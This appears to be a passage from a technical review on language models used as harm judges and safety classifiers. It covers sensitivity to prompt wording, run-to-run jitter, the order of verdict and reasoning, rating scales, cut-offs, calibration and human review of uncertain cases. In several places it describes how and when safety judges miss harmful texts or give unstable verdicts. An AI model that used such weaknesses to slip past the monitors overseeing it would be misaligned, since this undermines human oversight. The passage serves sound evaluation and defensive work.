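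The strict-to-lenient results suggest a different problem, which is that judges may overreact. ASSEBench, one of the two collections of agent records in the study, gives each record a human label under a strict standard and another under a lenient one. Weng and colleagues call a record clear if the two labels match. The four smaller judges nevertheless changed their verdicts on 30% to 68% of clear records when the policy became lenient. Some of these changes may be justified, because the policies in the experiment weren't the standards behind the human labels. They also gave opposite defaults, telling the judge to choose UNSAFE when in doubt under the strict policy and to lean towards SAFE under the lenient one. (Alloula and colleagues found that judges largely ignored altered definitions, but those definitions changed which topics counted as harmful, not how serious the harm had to be.)

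GPT-5.6-sol, which is larger than the other four models, had no excess flips under any equivalent rewrite. Its jitter of 6.3% is low enough to pass the 90% test in *JudgeSense*, so this stability is probably real, though 200 records may be too few to detect an effect of a few points. All 118 of its strict-to-lenient flips were towards SAFE.

Weng and colleagues still rate it "Fragile", because 31% of its flips under the rewrites occurred on clear records with an equivalent policy. That figure is a share of the flips, not of all verdicts. These flips could all be jitter, since the equivalent rewrites changed no more verdicts than reruns did.

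The 31% share of flips that fell on clear records under equivalent rewrites is also not unusually high. About two-thirds of the ASSEBench records in the 200-record samples were clear, and three of the five rewrites were equivalent, so if flips were spread evenly, 2/3 × 3/5 = 40% of them would do so. The "Fragile" rating comes from a composite score in which this share accounts for GPT-5.6-sol's entire deduction. By the same formula, a judge that flipped only once in the whole experiment would score zero if that flip was on a clear record under an equivalent rewrite.

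The excess flip rate on clear records alone is more informative. For the smaller judges, it ranged from 2.7% for GPT-5.4-mini to about 6.5% for Gemini, so cosmetic rewrites changed some verdicts that should have been easy. Flips caused by jitter are also errors, but the remedy is to repeat the runs rather than improve the policy's wording.

### Practical responses

The simplest response is to fix the prompt and publish all of it, including the user message. Others can then reproduce the harm rate, and every model under test gets the same instructions. For a commercial judge, the model version and date matter too. Weng and colleagues propose a "Judge Card" that records these details along with the jitter and the treatment of malformed answers. However, fixing the prompt only makes the result repeatable. A benchmark that used just one of Zhang's two expert prompts would have reported either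 13.3% or 33.3% for DeepSeek V3, and readers would not have known that the other prompt gave a different figure.

Running the judge with several wordings shows how much the harm rate depends on the wording. Yorke recommends choosing the wordings in advance, which stops an evaluator from picking the most flattering result. In Zhang's data, DeepSeek V3's lowest harm rate across the 12 wordings is more than twice GPT-4.1's highest, so every wording supports the conclusion that DeepSeek V3 is less safe.

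When two models have similar rates, their ranges can hide a consistent order. Sonnet had a higher rate than Kimi K2.5 under 11 of the 12 prompts, even though their ranges overlap heavily (4.8% to 21.9% for Sonnet and 3.9% to 17.7% for Kimi K2.5). Zhang describes this pair as "frequently reversed" because the order changed in 67.9% of random resamples of the requests, but a different order under just one prompt is enough to count as a change. A table with one row per prompt shows both the uncertainty in the rates and the consistency of the order.

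An evaluator can also combine the wordings by majority vote. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tried five wordings of prompts that judge text quality. On yes/no questions, the original prompt agreed with the consensus 94.7% of the time, so they consider voting barely worth the extra model calls for binary verdicts. Harm verdicts may be less stable, since at least a fifth of the verdicts on DeepSeek V3 must have changed between the two expert prompts. Voting doesn't necessarily improve accuracy, either. If the strictest wordings give the correct verdicts, a majority vote will override them, and only human labels can show whether this has happened.

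Some variation is normal even among people. When Subasic and colleagues gave human annotators the same rewordings, agreement was 0.80 on Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but works for more than two labellers. Five judge models averaged 0.40.

Repeated runs deal with jitter, which Yorke found ranged from 2.0% to 21.2% depending on the prompt, so each wording needs its own set of runs. Both the change in the harm rate between runs and the number of individual verdicts that change are worth reporting. A benchmark can tolerate changes that cancel out, but someone using the verdicts to filter training data can't. Repeating a single prompt doesn't remove the effect of its wording. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two judges compare answers to 10 questions using two equivalent prompts, with 20 runs of each. The majority preference still differed between the prompts in 5 of the 20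 judge-question pairs.

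## Giving the verdict before or after the reasoning

Judge prompts often ask for an explanation as well as a verdict. Whichever comes first can influence the other, but not the reverse.

If the verdict comes first, the model has to produce it in a single forward pass. That pass runs through a fixed number of layers, so a subtle case gets no more steps of computation than an obvious one. An explanation written afterwards can't change the recorded verdict, even if the two contradict each other, as Villuri and colleagues found in some cases.

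If the judge writes its reasoning first, that reasoning becomes part of the input to the verdict. For example, the judge might write that a supposed bomb recipe lists only ingredients for a sauce, and the forward pass that produces the verdict can then use that sentence, whether or not it is correct.

### The order of fields in JSON

A judge that returns JSON can give the same two fields in either order:

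`{"classification": "Unsafe", "reasoning": "..."}`

`{"reasoning": "...", "classification": "Unsafe"}`

A program that parses these lines gets the same data from both, because field order has no meaning in JSON. But the model writes the verdict before the reasoning in the first line and after it in the second. A developer who reorders the fields to tidy up a schema can therefore change how the judge reaches its verdicts without noticing any difference in the parsed output.

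The instructions and the schema can also conflict. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes how JSON mode can force a model to fill in the answer before it has finished reasoning. If a prompt includes "think step by step" but the software allows only a format that starts with the label, the judge has to give the label before its reasoning. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) use a JSON reasoning schema that avoids this by putting a `reason` field before `answer`.

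Field order matters less for models that produce hidden reasoning before their visible answer, because even a label in the first field comes after that reasoning. To get a one-pass verdict from such a model, the user has to switch the reasoning off.

*Order Matters in Hallucination* (2024) found that models gave inconsistent answers to the same question depending on whether the prompt asked for the answer or the reasoning first. No test of harm verdicts seems to have changed only this order. The closest experiment, described below, compares a reasoning field followed by a label with a label alone.

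### How reasoning narrows the scores

Suppose a judge could write many explanations for a borderline text, of which 60% would conclude that it is harmful and 40% that it is harmless. Once the judge has written one, the verdict is nearly settled, and the probability of "harmful" is perhaps 0.99 or 0.01. The average over all the explanations is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.60, but a single run gives only one of the extremes, so estimating the average would require sampling many explanations. A judge that answers immediately hasn't written an explanation that would settle the verdict, so its probability can stay near the middle.

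Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured this narrowing in judges that rated the quality of responses from 1 to 9. For GPT-4o, the standard deviation of its probability distribution over the nine ratings averaged about 0.8 points without reasoning and 0.3 points with it. For Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning reduced it from about 0.8 to 0.5.

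In *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues tracked the same process in harm verdicts by stopping a judge's reasoning after each token and reading the probability of "Unsafe" at that point. For one harmless request, the probability rose from 9% to 99% as the reasoning went on. The average over all false alarms also rose steadily, but this is partly due to how false alarms are defined. A harmless text counts as a false alarm only if its probability ends above 50%, so any that started below 50% had to rise.

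*Cherry-pick Override* provides the extreme case, a fact-checking judge (gpt-oss-120b) whose verdict token merely copied its written conclusion. The judge was allowed to answer that the evidence conflicted, but it took a side on 57 claims that the dataset labels as conflicting. The "conflicting" verdict was not among the 20 most likely tokens for any of those claims.

GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 could often identify the conflict when asked about it directly. In a separate test, *Cherry-pick Override* gave them the same evidence in a fresh prompt and asked whether it pointed both ways. They identified the conflict in about two-thirds of the cases where they had earlier taken a side.

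A verdict doesn't always follow from the reasoning before it. In another version of the test, the judges listed the evidence for and against each claim before giving a verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra took a side on 18% of the claims with conflicting evidence (27 cases), down from 29%. But in 18 of those 27 cases, its list included evidence against the side it took. The rate at which it mistakenly called one-sided evidence conflicting also rose from 9% to 20%.

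A model's written reasoning may sometimes justify a decision the model had largely reached before it started writing. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) used a probe on a model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning to predict whether the final response would refuse or comply, with a balanced accuracy between 76% and 88%. The models in that study were answering requests, not judging them, so the figures may differ for judges.

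### Choosing the better of two responses

Wang, Zhang and Choi tested whether reasoning made GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, which is fine-tuned for evaluation, more accurate as judges. The judges had to identify the better of two responses in 2,985 pairs from RewardBench and in 1,132 pairs from MT-Bench on which human raters agreed unanimously. A judge rated each response alone, rated both in one prompt, or named the better one. When asked to reason, it wrote a brief explanation before giving its ratings or choice.

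The researchers took either the most likely rating or the probability-weighted mean of the ratings as the model's judgment. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. When they used the mean, leaving out the reasoning gave better results in 30 of 40 comparisons.

Averaging over a judge's possible ratings gains little when reasoning has already put nearly all the probability on one of them. When Llama rated each RewardBench response alone, using the mean instead of the most likely rating raised accuracy from 69.6% to 72.7% with reasoning, and from 72.2% to 79.3% without it.

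The table gives accuracy in percent on RewardBench's Safety subset, first with reasoning and then without.

| Judge | Each response rated alone, most likely rating | Each response rated alone, mean | Better response named, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.3 / 88.5 | 90.3 / 89.7 | 88.5 / 90.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 / 78.2 | 73.0 / 80.8 | 78.1 / 72.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 79.9 / 75.7 | 79.9 / 79.6 | 73.1 / 67.7 |
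| Prometheus-2-7B | 65.9 / 73.4 | 65.7 / 76.6 | 74.2 / 55.5 |

GPT-4o's ratings were about equally accurate with or without reasoning. When the mean was used, Llama and Prometheus did much better without reasoning, while Mistral hardly changed. All three small judges needed reasoning when they had to pick the better of two responses, probably because comparing two texts in one prompt is harder for a small model.

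Judging whether one response is harmful seems closer to rating it alone than to comparing two responses, but the Safety subset still tests whether a judge picks the better of two. Much of the mean rating's advantage over the most likely rating comes from breaking ties. Without reasoning, Llama's most likely ratings were equal for 35% of RewardBench pairs, and comparing the means gave the correct choice in 69% of those. A verdict on a single response can't produce a tie, so that part of the advantage disappears. Wang, Zhang and Choi also tried only one reasoning prompt for each format, and the models they used as judges are now old.

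### Reasoning before a harm verdict

Chegini and colleagues tested harm verdicts directly, on four sets of requests and five sets of responses. Without reasoning, the program began the judge's answer with `{"classification": "` and compared the scores for "Safe" and "Unsafe", a forced read after a prefill. With reasoning, the judge first filled in a reasoning field, and the program then made the same comparison. The prompts included two sample outputs to show the required format.

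The table gives results for five general models, first with reasoning and then without. For the last column, the researchers raised each judge's cut-off until it flagged no more than 1% of the harmless texts.

| Judge | Accuracy | Harmful texts caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B | 65.8% / 54.5% | 3.5% / 21.7% |
| Llama-3 8B | 77.7% / 80.0% | 29.5% / 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.9% / 78.6% | 21.7% / 33.5% |
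| Qwen2.5 14B | 81.9% / 79.4% | 30.4% / 32.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 81.8% / 80.5% | 24.1% / 36.1% |

Reasoning raised the smallest judge's accuracy by 11 points but changed the others' by at most 2.5. These are averages, and the effect on individual test sets was sometimes larger. On two sets of requests, reasoning raised the 14B Qwen model's accuracy from 70.2% to 83.7% (OpenAI's moderation set) and lowered it from 85.5% to 82.5% (Aegis). The 8B Llama model was more accurate without reasoning on all five sets of responses.

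Part of reasoning's effect is to change how readily a judge flags text. Without reasoning, the 8B Llama model wrongly flagged 1,095 harmless texts. With reasoning, it cleared 705 of them but wrongly flagged 63 others. Since its overall accuracy still fell, it must have missed many more harmful texts. Someone who mainly wants fewer false alarms might accept that, but it would be a bad tradeoff when searching for rare dangerous material.

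With a strict cut-off, reasoning lowered the share of harmful texts caught for all five judges, because it narrowed the gap between their confidence in correct flags and in false alarms. When a judge gives both 99% confidence, no cut-off can remove the false alarms without losing many of the correct flags. Reasoning also lowered the share caught by QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason. When prompted to give a confidence score as well as a verdict, it caught 16.8% of harmful texts with reasoning on and 30.6% with it off.

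Chegini and colleagues also averaged the probabilities each judge gave in the two modes. This kept accuracy within about a point of the better mode for all five general models and recovered most of the loss at the strict cut-off. Averaging saves no time, because the judge still has to write out its reasoning. The five models date from 2024, and there seems to be no comparable test of harm verdicts from the newest large models.

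### Which tasks and model sizes gain

The best recent evidence on model size comes from grading solutions rather than judging harm. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave small judges a question, a reference answer and a student's solution, and asked whether the solution was correct. Thirteen judges did this twice, once with a limit of 10 tokens and once with up to 8,192 tokens for reasoning. Each figure below is the accuracy over 64,824 verdicts.

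| Judge | 10 tokens | Up to 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 67.9% | 76.4% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 43.2% | 65.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 87.6% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.5% | 86.6% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 86.8% | 83.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 89.5% | 87.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 89.6% | 87.2% |

All four judges below 2 billion parameters improved with reasoning. The four with 3 to 4 billion parameters changed by about two points or less. Of the five larger judges, four did better with the short verdict, by 1.5 to 3.1 points, while Qwen2.5 7B gained nine points from reasoning.

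Whether reasoning helped also depended on the task. On maths, 8 of the 13 judges did better with short verdicts. The prompt supplied the correct answer, so judging a solution often meant only comparing two final answers. On general tasks such as commonsense questions, 8 of the 13 did better with reasoning. Qwen3 4B rose from 71.4% to 94.6% on WinoGrande, where the answer depends on working out what a pronoun refers to.

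A harm judge normally has no reference answer, so the maths result is a poor guide to harm. If the pattern carries over, reasoning should help most with texts whose harm depends on an inference, such as coded requests or instructions spread over several steps. Nobody seems to have tested that directly. The short prompt also told judges to look only at the final answer, so the two conditions differed in more than length.

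Longer reasoning can make a judge more sensitive to its instructions. Telling Phi-4-mini to be strict lowered its accuracy from 87.6% to 75.7% with reasoning, but only from 88.2% to 86.9% without it. Laddha and colleagues tested five judges with such personas, and for two of them, accuracy varied less between personas when the judge reasoned.

### What JSON costs in accuracy

Asking for reasoning in JSON can make the reasoning worse. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) gave ten models maths, science and logic problems and asked for answers in plain text or in one of four formats, including JSON. For the six open models, requesting a format without enforcing it lowered average accuracy by 0.9 to 6.6 percentage points. When constrained decoding enforced the format by masking tokens that would break it, the losses were 2.3 to 8.7 points, so most of the loss came from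 the request itself.

Without constrained decoding, three newer commercial models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) lost nothing on average. The open models recovered most of their losses when they answered in plain text and converted the answer in a second step.

Nguyen and colleagues offer a proof that masking can't lower accuracy if the prompt, reasoning and required format stay the same. At each step, the mask divides the probability of a correct token by the total probability of the permitted tokens, which is at most 1. In the earlier example, this raised the probability of "1" from 0.30 to 0.56, which helps if "1" is correct.

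The proof counts every answer outside the format as wrong, even a sentence that correctly calls the text harmful. Because it holds the reasoning fixed, it doesn't cover a mask that stops a judge from reasoning at all. In the experiments, masking generally matched or improved accuracy under the same prompt, which supports the narrower claim. But when the task was to join the last letters of four names, five of six Qwen models did better if they reasoned in plain text before writing JSON than if they reasoned inside the JSON.

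Other estimates vary widely. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites one study in which enforcing a schema lowered scores by up to 8.7 points and another that found no causal effect in 43 of 48 scenarios. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that a rigid schema hurts models with fewer than 3 billion parameters more than larger ones, and that these small models may then give a wrong answer in valid JSON. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) tested order-taking agents and found that enforcing a schema changed the share of correct orders by −1.7 to +4.3 points across four models.

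None of these experiments measured harm verdicts. Structured formats seem to hurt performance mainly when the model writes its reasoning inside them, so a judge that returns only a label probably loses little by putting it in JSON. For a small open model that has to reason first, reasoning in plain text and then giving a short verdict is safer.

### The cost in time

Most measurements of how much time reasoning adds come from fine-tuned classifiers, but a zero-shot judge also has to write its reasoning token by token. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), a classifier that argued both sides before deciding took 0.664 seconds per request, against 0.067 seconds for one that didn't reason. At those speeds, judging 100,000 texts one after another would take about 18 hours with reasoning and under two hours without.

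The gap in running time depends on the models and the hardware. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports about 10 seconds for a classifier that wrote roughly 238 tokens per verdict and 68 milliseconds for one that returned only a label. The label-only classifier was also more accurate at classifying responses. Shorter reasoning narrows the gap. In earlier measurements that the dual-hypothesis study cites, unrestricted reasoning added 171% to the running time, while a single sentence of reasoning added 35%.

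Short and reasoned verdicts usually differ less in price than in output length, because the price of each also includes reading the prompt. Laddha and colleagues estimate that short verdicts are nearly 800 times cheaper, but they assume that a reasoned verdict uses all 8,192 tokens and that reading the prompt costs almost nothing. Suppose the prompt has 1,000 tokens and each output token costs five times as much as an input token. A 10-token verdict then costs as much as 1,050 input tokens, and a 270-token reasoned verdict costs as much as 2,350, or 2.2 times as much. Even a verdict that used all 8,192 tokens would cost only about 40 times as much as the short one.

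Putting the verdict first lets a program skip the explanation when nobody needs it. In *REALGUARD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) timed ThinkGuard, a fine-tuned classifier that gives its verdict first. It took 38 milliseconds to produce the label and another 1.45 seconds to explain it. A moderation team could request explanations only for the flagged texts that a person will review, though each explanation comes after the decision and plays no part in it.

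## Rating scales, thresholds and the confidence behind a token

When a judge rates harm on a scale, a program turns the rating into a verdict by counting every score at or above a cut-off as harmful. Suppose a judge rates 1,000 responses from 1 (harmless) to 5 (severely harmful), and people have labelled 100 of them harmful. The same ratings can give very different harm rates:

| Scores that count as harmful | Harmful responses missed | False alarms | Measured harm rate |
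|---|---|---|---|
| 5 only | 55 | 10 | 5.5% |
| 4 and 5 | 20 | 40 | 12.0% |
| 3 to 5 | 10 | 90 | 18.0% |
| 2 to 5 | 5 | 200 | 29.5% |

Published cut-offs differ. The judge in *RedDarwin* (2026) scores responses from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counts as harmful. Two people scored 100 of the responses with the same rubric and cut-off, and they agreed with the judge's verdicts on 95 and 96 of them. This supports the scoring but doesn't test whether 5 is the right cut-off. JADES, an evaluator that scores responses from 0 to 1, uses a cut-off of 0.25, equivalent to a 2 on a five-point scale, so it can count partial help that a 5-only rule would ignore.

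Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, ran several evaluators on 400 human-labelled responses, counting partial success as success. With the same judge model, JADES and StrongReject, which both produce scores, had F1 scores of 92.5% and 89.8%, while JailbreakBench's single yes-or-no prompt had 81.2%. Differences other than the scale may explain this gap. JADES splits each request into sub-questions and scores the answers separately, while StrongReject checks for a refusal and then rates how convincing and specific the response is. No published test seems to have kept the judge and the definition of harm fixed and changed only whether the judge answered with a verdict or a score.

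### What each number means

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, October 2026) is the most thorough recent comparison of scales. Ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, rated 521 sentences for toxicity and 501 for sentiment. Fifteen people had rated each toxicity sentence from 1 to 7, and ten had rated each sentiment sentence. Each model used four scales and three prompts, for a total of 120 combinations per task. Only the shortest prompt was zero-shot, since the other two contained examples.

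The table gives the toxicity results, converted to points on the 1-to-7 scale. The error is the average distance between a judge's rating of a sentence and the average human rating. The bias is the absolute difference between the judge's overall average and the overall human average.

| Scale | Average error | Average bias | Largest bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
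| 0 to 1, two decimals | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.32 |

The scale from −3 to 3 did worst, and judges using it mostly overestimated toxicity. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suspect that the judges treated 0 as "neutral". That is correct for sentiment, but on the toxicity scale 0 means "moderately toxic", and a harmless sentence should get −3. The problem shrank when the prompt described every value. Across all four scales, the average toxicity bias fell from 0.21 with the shortest prompt to 0.12 with the longest.

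The finer scales had slightly smaller errors, partly because they require less rounding. The human rating is an average, such as 3.4, so even a perfect judge restricted to whole numbers from 1 to 7 would be off by about a quarter of a point on average. This rounding can change a harm verdict only when the rating is near the cut-off.

Changing the scale alone moved a judge's average toxicity rating by as much as 0.93 points. Without the −3 to 3 scale, the average shift was only 0.07, about half the 0.15 that came from changing the model. No model was consistently best. GLM-5.3 ranked first in four of the 12 toxicity set-ups and ninth in two others. Averaging three judges built on different models reduced the toxicity bias by 35%, a more dependable gain than trying to pick the best one. The study provides less evidence about severe harm, because the researchers left out the most toxic sentences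 to protect the human raters.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff also tested binary verdicts, though on correctness. Each judge saw one of 600 hard exam questions, the right answer and another model's answer, and had to say whether that answer was correct. Average accuracy was 96.5%, and lowering the models' reasoning effort hardly changed it. (The correct labels came partly from the judges' own majority verdicts, which probably flatters them.)

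The prompt had a much larger effect on the kind of error. Wrong answers that the judge accepted made up 81.3% of the 406 errors with the shortest prompt and 52.4% of the 475 errors with the longest. Their number fell from about 330 to 249, while the number of rejected correct answers tripled from about 76 to 226. The share of errors that were accepted wrong answers also varied by model, from 41% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 97% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. A longer harm prompt could similarly lead to fewer misses and more false alarms without much change in accuracy, though a harm judge has no answer key to compare against.

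An earlier comparison favours a coarser scale. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models and 12 graduate students rate the same items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. On 25 statements about social groups from the ToxiGen dataset, agreement between the models and the students (where 1 is perfect) was 0.862, 0.832 and 0.834 respectively, a small difference for so few items. Across all 150 items in the study, agreement was lowest on the 0 to 10 scale (0.805, against 0.853 for 0 to 5), but the students also agreed least with one another on that scale, so the models may not have caused the drop. Raters could also give fractional scores, which a one-token answer rules out.

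The two studies disagree about whether fine or coarse scales work better, but both found small differences between ordinary scales. A short scale with a written description of every level is therefore a reasonable default, and it keeps each score to one token.

### Scores that bunch together

A judge scoring from 0 to 100 may use only a few of the 101 possible values. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored the quality of responses to 5,000 prompts but used only about 20 different values. Its scores tied in 66.5% of comparisons between similar responses, while the reference scores tied in 16.1%.

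The judge could often tell apart responses that it had scored equally. In 3,662 pairs, it gave both responses the same score although the reference scores favoured one. When asked directly which response was better, it picked one in 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time.

If harm scores bunch in the same way, moving the cut-off changes the number of flagged responses in jumps. Suppose 80 responses score exactly 70 and none score from 71 to 74. Raising the cut-off from 70 to 71 clears all 80 at once, and raising it further to 74 changes nothing. The probability of a yes-or-no token has no such steps, so a binary judge whose probabilities are visible can offer a more adjustable cut-off than a judge that writes a score out of 100. Averaging over the score tokens also gives a rating judge a finer output. When an interface hides the probabilities, a written score is one of the few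 ways to get an adjustable cut-off.

### Whether the token's probability measures confidence

A forced read of 0.95 for "harmful" means that the model strongly prefers that token to the other one. The verdict has a 95% chance of being right only if the judge is well calibrated, which researchers have to check against labelled texts.

The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts verdicts into bins by confidence, which here means the probability of the chosen label, and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its verdicts that were right:

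ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts. On 80 of them its average confidence is 95%, and 68 (85%) are right. On the other 20 its average confidence is 60%, and 13 (65%) are right. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.09, or 9%.

A low ECE doesn't make a judge useful. If 10% of texts are harmful, a judge that calls every text harmless with 90% confidence has an ECE of zero.

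In a study first released in 2024, Liu and colleagues measured the calibration of nine fine-tuned classifiers on 12 datasets. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for requests (WildGuard) and 11.4% for responses (MD-Judge). On one set of requests, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard each gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence. WildGuard classified requests written as jailbreaks well but was poorly calibrated on them, with an F1 score of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%. Its ECE on responses ranged from 9.2% to 37.3% depending on which model wrote them (Qwen was lowest and Koala highest), so a calibration check on one model's responses may not hold for another's.

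In some classifiers, a single word could also change the probabilities a lot. When the whole request was the word "unsafe", which asks for nothing harmful, three of the six classifiers gave it less than a 20% chance of being safe. Llama Guard's probability of "safe" fell from 75.5% for a blank space to 18.2% for that word, while WildGuard's fell only from 99.5% to 92.0%.

Calibration still varies among newer classifiers. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), LLaDA-Guard has the best average expected calibration error (ECE), at 8.75%. Qwen3Guard classifies well, but its confidence estimates are less reliable.

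The best measurements of general models as zero-shot harm judges come from Hu's benchmark of about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, in seven datasets. The judges output a confidence score from 1 to 10 with each verdict. The last two columns of the table cover temperature scaling, explained below.

| Judge | ECE, token probability | ECE, stated confidence | Best temperature | ECE, token probability after scaling |
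|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.6% | 8.8% | 5.9 | 3.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16.8% | 10.5% | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.5% | 8.6% | 8.1 | 5.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 19.7% | 16.6% | 5.7 | 3.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 12.7% | 4.0% | 2.7 | 4.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8% | 18.9% | 9.0 | 11.8% |

All six judges were overconfident. Their average calibration errors also don't show the large differences between harmful and harmless texts. Llama, which flags nearly everything, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 3% on harmful texts and 73% on harmless ones. OLMo's token probabilities were among the best calibrated, yet it missed 54% of the harmful texts.

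These are older models, but GPT-4.1-mini, which Hu ran for reference, had an ECE of 14.6%, higher than two of the six. GPT-5.4-mini can't be checked the same way because its interface doesn't show the probabilities. Outside harm judgment, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that current commercial models were still overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks. If harm judges follow this pattern, their confidence will be least reliable on the borderline texts where people most want to use it.

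### Asking the judge how sure it is

A judge can instead write out a probability in words or digits. In 490 pairwise quality comparisons, Landesberg prompted a judge to write the probability that response A was better, and compared these written probabilities with its token probabilities. The written probabilities had an average calibration error of 0.12, against 0.27 for the token probabilities. When the token probability of A was above 0.8, it averaged 0.98, but A won only 61% of the time. When the written probability was above 0.8, it averaged 0.88 and A won 76% of the time.

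Those two averages weight every bin equally, however few verdicts it holds, so they aren't ECEs and can't be compared with the figures in the table. (In the two-bin example, equal weighting would give 7.5% instead of 9%.) The result is still in the same direction as for Hu's harm verdicts, where stated confidence had the lower ECE for all six judges.

Models can still be wrong often when they state high confidence. In *ObjexMT* (2025), models read jailbreak conversations and named the attacker's hidden objective, a harder task than giving a yes-or-no verdict. Among answers given with at least 90% confidence, Claude Sonnet 4 was wrong 14.9% of the time and Qwen3-235B 47.7%.

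For all six of Hu's judges, token probabilities were better than stated confidence at ranking verdicts from most to least likely to be right, perhaps partly because a scale from 1 to 10 leaves many verdicts tied. Token probability is therefore more useful for deciding which verdicts to check first, although stated confidence is the better estimate of how likely a verdict is to be right.

### Temperature scaling

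If a judge's probabilities are in roughly the right order but too extreme, temperature scaling can correct them. It divides the gap between the two verdict logits by a constant T before converting it to a probability:

p(harmful) = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap / T))

A gap of 3 between the two logits gives "harmful" a probability of 0.95. Dividing the logits by a temperature of T = 2 reduces the gap to 1.5 and the probability to 0.82. The verdict is still "harmful", because dividing by a positive number never changes which logit is larger. The ranking of texts by probability also stays the same. Researchers choose T by finding the value that makes the correct labels for a set of labelled texts most probable overall.

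Hu fitted one temperature per judge on half of the items and tested it on the other half. The ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, and for five of the six judges it ended up lower than the ECE of the uncorrected stated confidence. The fitted temperatures show how extreme the original probabilities were. Llama's was 9.0, which reduces a raw confidence of 99% to about 62%.

The labelled texts need to resemble the ones the judge will see. Liu and colleagues fitted temperatures for their classifiers on one small set of requests and applied them everywhere. WildGuard's average ECE for requests fell only from 14.4% to 14.0%, and MD-Judge's for responses rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) trains one correction on three open models and applies it to other models and datasets, including WildGuard's, to avoid fitting each model separately.

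The accuracy of a scaled probability also depends on the share of harmful texts. Suppose a value of 0.90, or odds of 9 to 1, is accurate on a test set that is half harmful. If only 1% of the texts in actual use are harmful, but the harmful and harmless texts otherwise resemble those in the test set, the odds are 99 times lower, at 1 to 11, which is a probability of about 8%. Temperature scaling can't make this adjustment, because it leaves a probability of 0.50 unchanged. For the same reason, it can't remove a bias towards one label, which contextual calibration tries to do by moving the cut-off.

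### Choosing a cut-off when the errors cost different amounts

If missing a harmful text costs more than a false alarm, the cut-off should be lower. Flagging a text is worthwhile when p × (cost of a miss) is greater than (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm), which gives

cut-off = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the cut-off is 0.50. If a miss is ten times as bad, the cut-off is 1/11, or about 0.09. The formula behind these cut-offs works only with calibrated probabilities.

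One way to choose a cut-off is to count the errors each candidate makes on labelled data. In the table that opened this section, if misses and false alarms count equally, "4 and 5" is the best rule, with 20 misses and 40 false alarms, a total of 60. If a miss counts as much as ten false alarms, the weighted total for that rule is 240, compared with 190 for "3 to 5". The cut-off will look slightly better than it is on the texts used to choose it, so the final error rates should be measured on a second labelled set.

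The best judge also depends on how serious a miss is compared with a false alarm. Hu gives each judge a penalty that adds up its false alarms and misses, weighted by how common harm is and how much a miss counts. When harmful content is rare and both errors count equally, OLMo beats the other judges because it raises few false alarms. With 5% harmful content, its average penalty per text is 0.12, against 0.18 for Qwen2.5-32B. Flagging nothing would bring a penalty of only 0.05, so neither judge is worth using at its default cut-off under those assumptions. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, Qwen2.5-32B does better than OLMo, with a penalty of 0.22 against 0.36, and flagging nothing rises to 0.50.

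### Sending uncertain texts to a person

A program can also leave uncertain texts to human reviewers. In Hu's tests, Qwen2.5-32B was wrong on 13.6% of all items. Handing reviewers the 20% of items with its least confident verdicts would have cut its error rate on the rest to 7.3%, and handing them the least confident half would have cut it to 4.4%. For OLMo, handing over the least confident half would have cut the error rate only from 32.2% to 24.7%, because many of its wrong verdicts had high confidence. Temperature scaling wouldn't have helped, since it doesn't change which verdicts are least confident.

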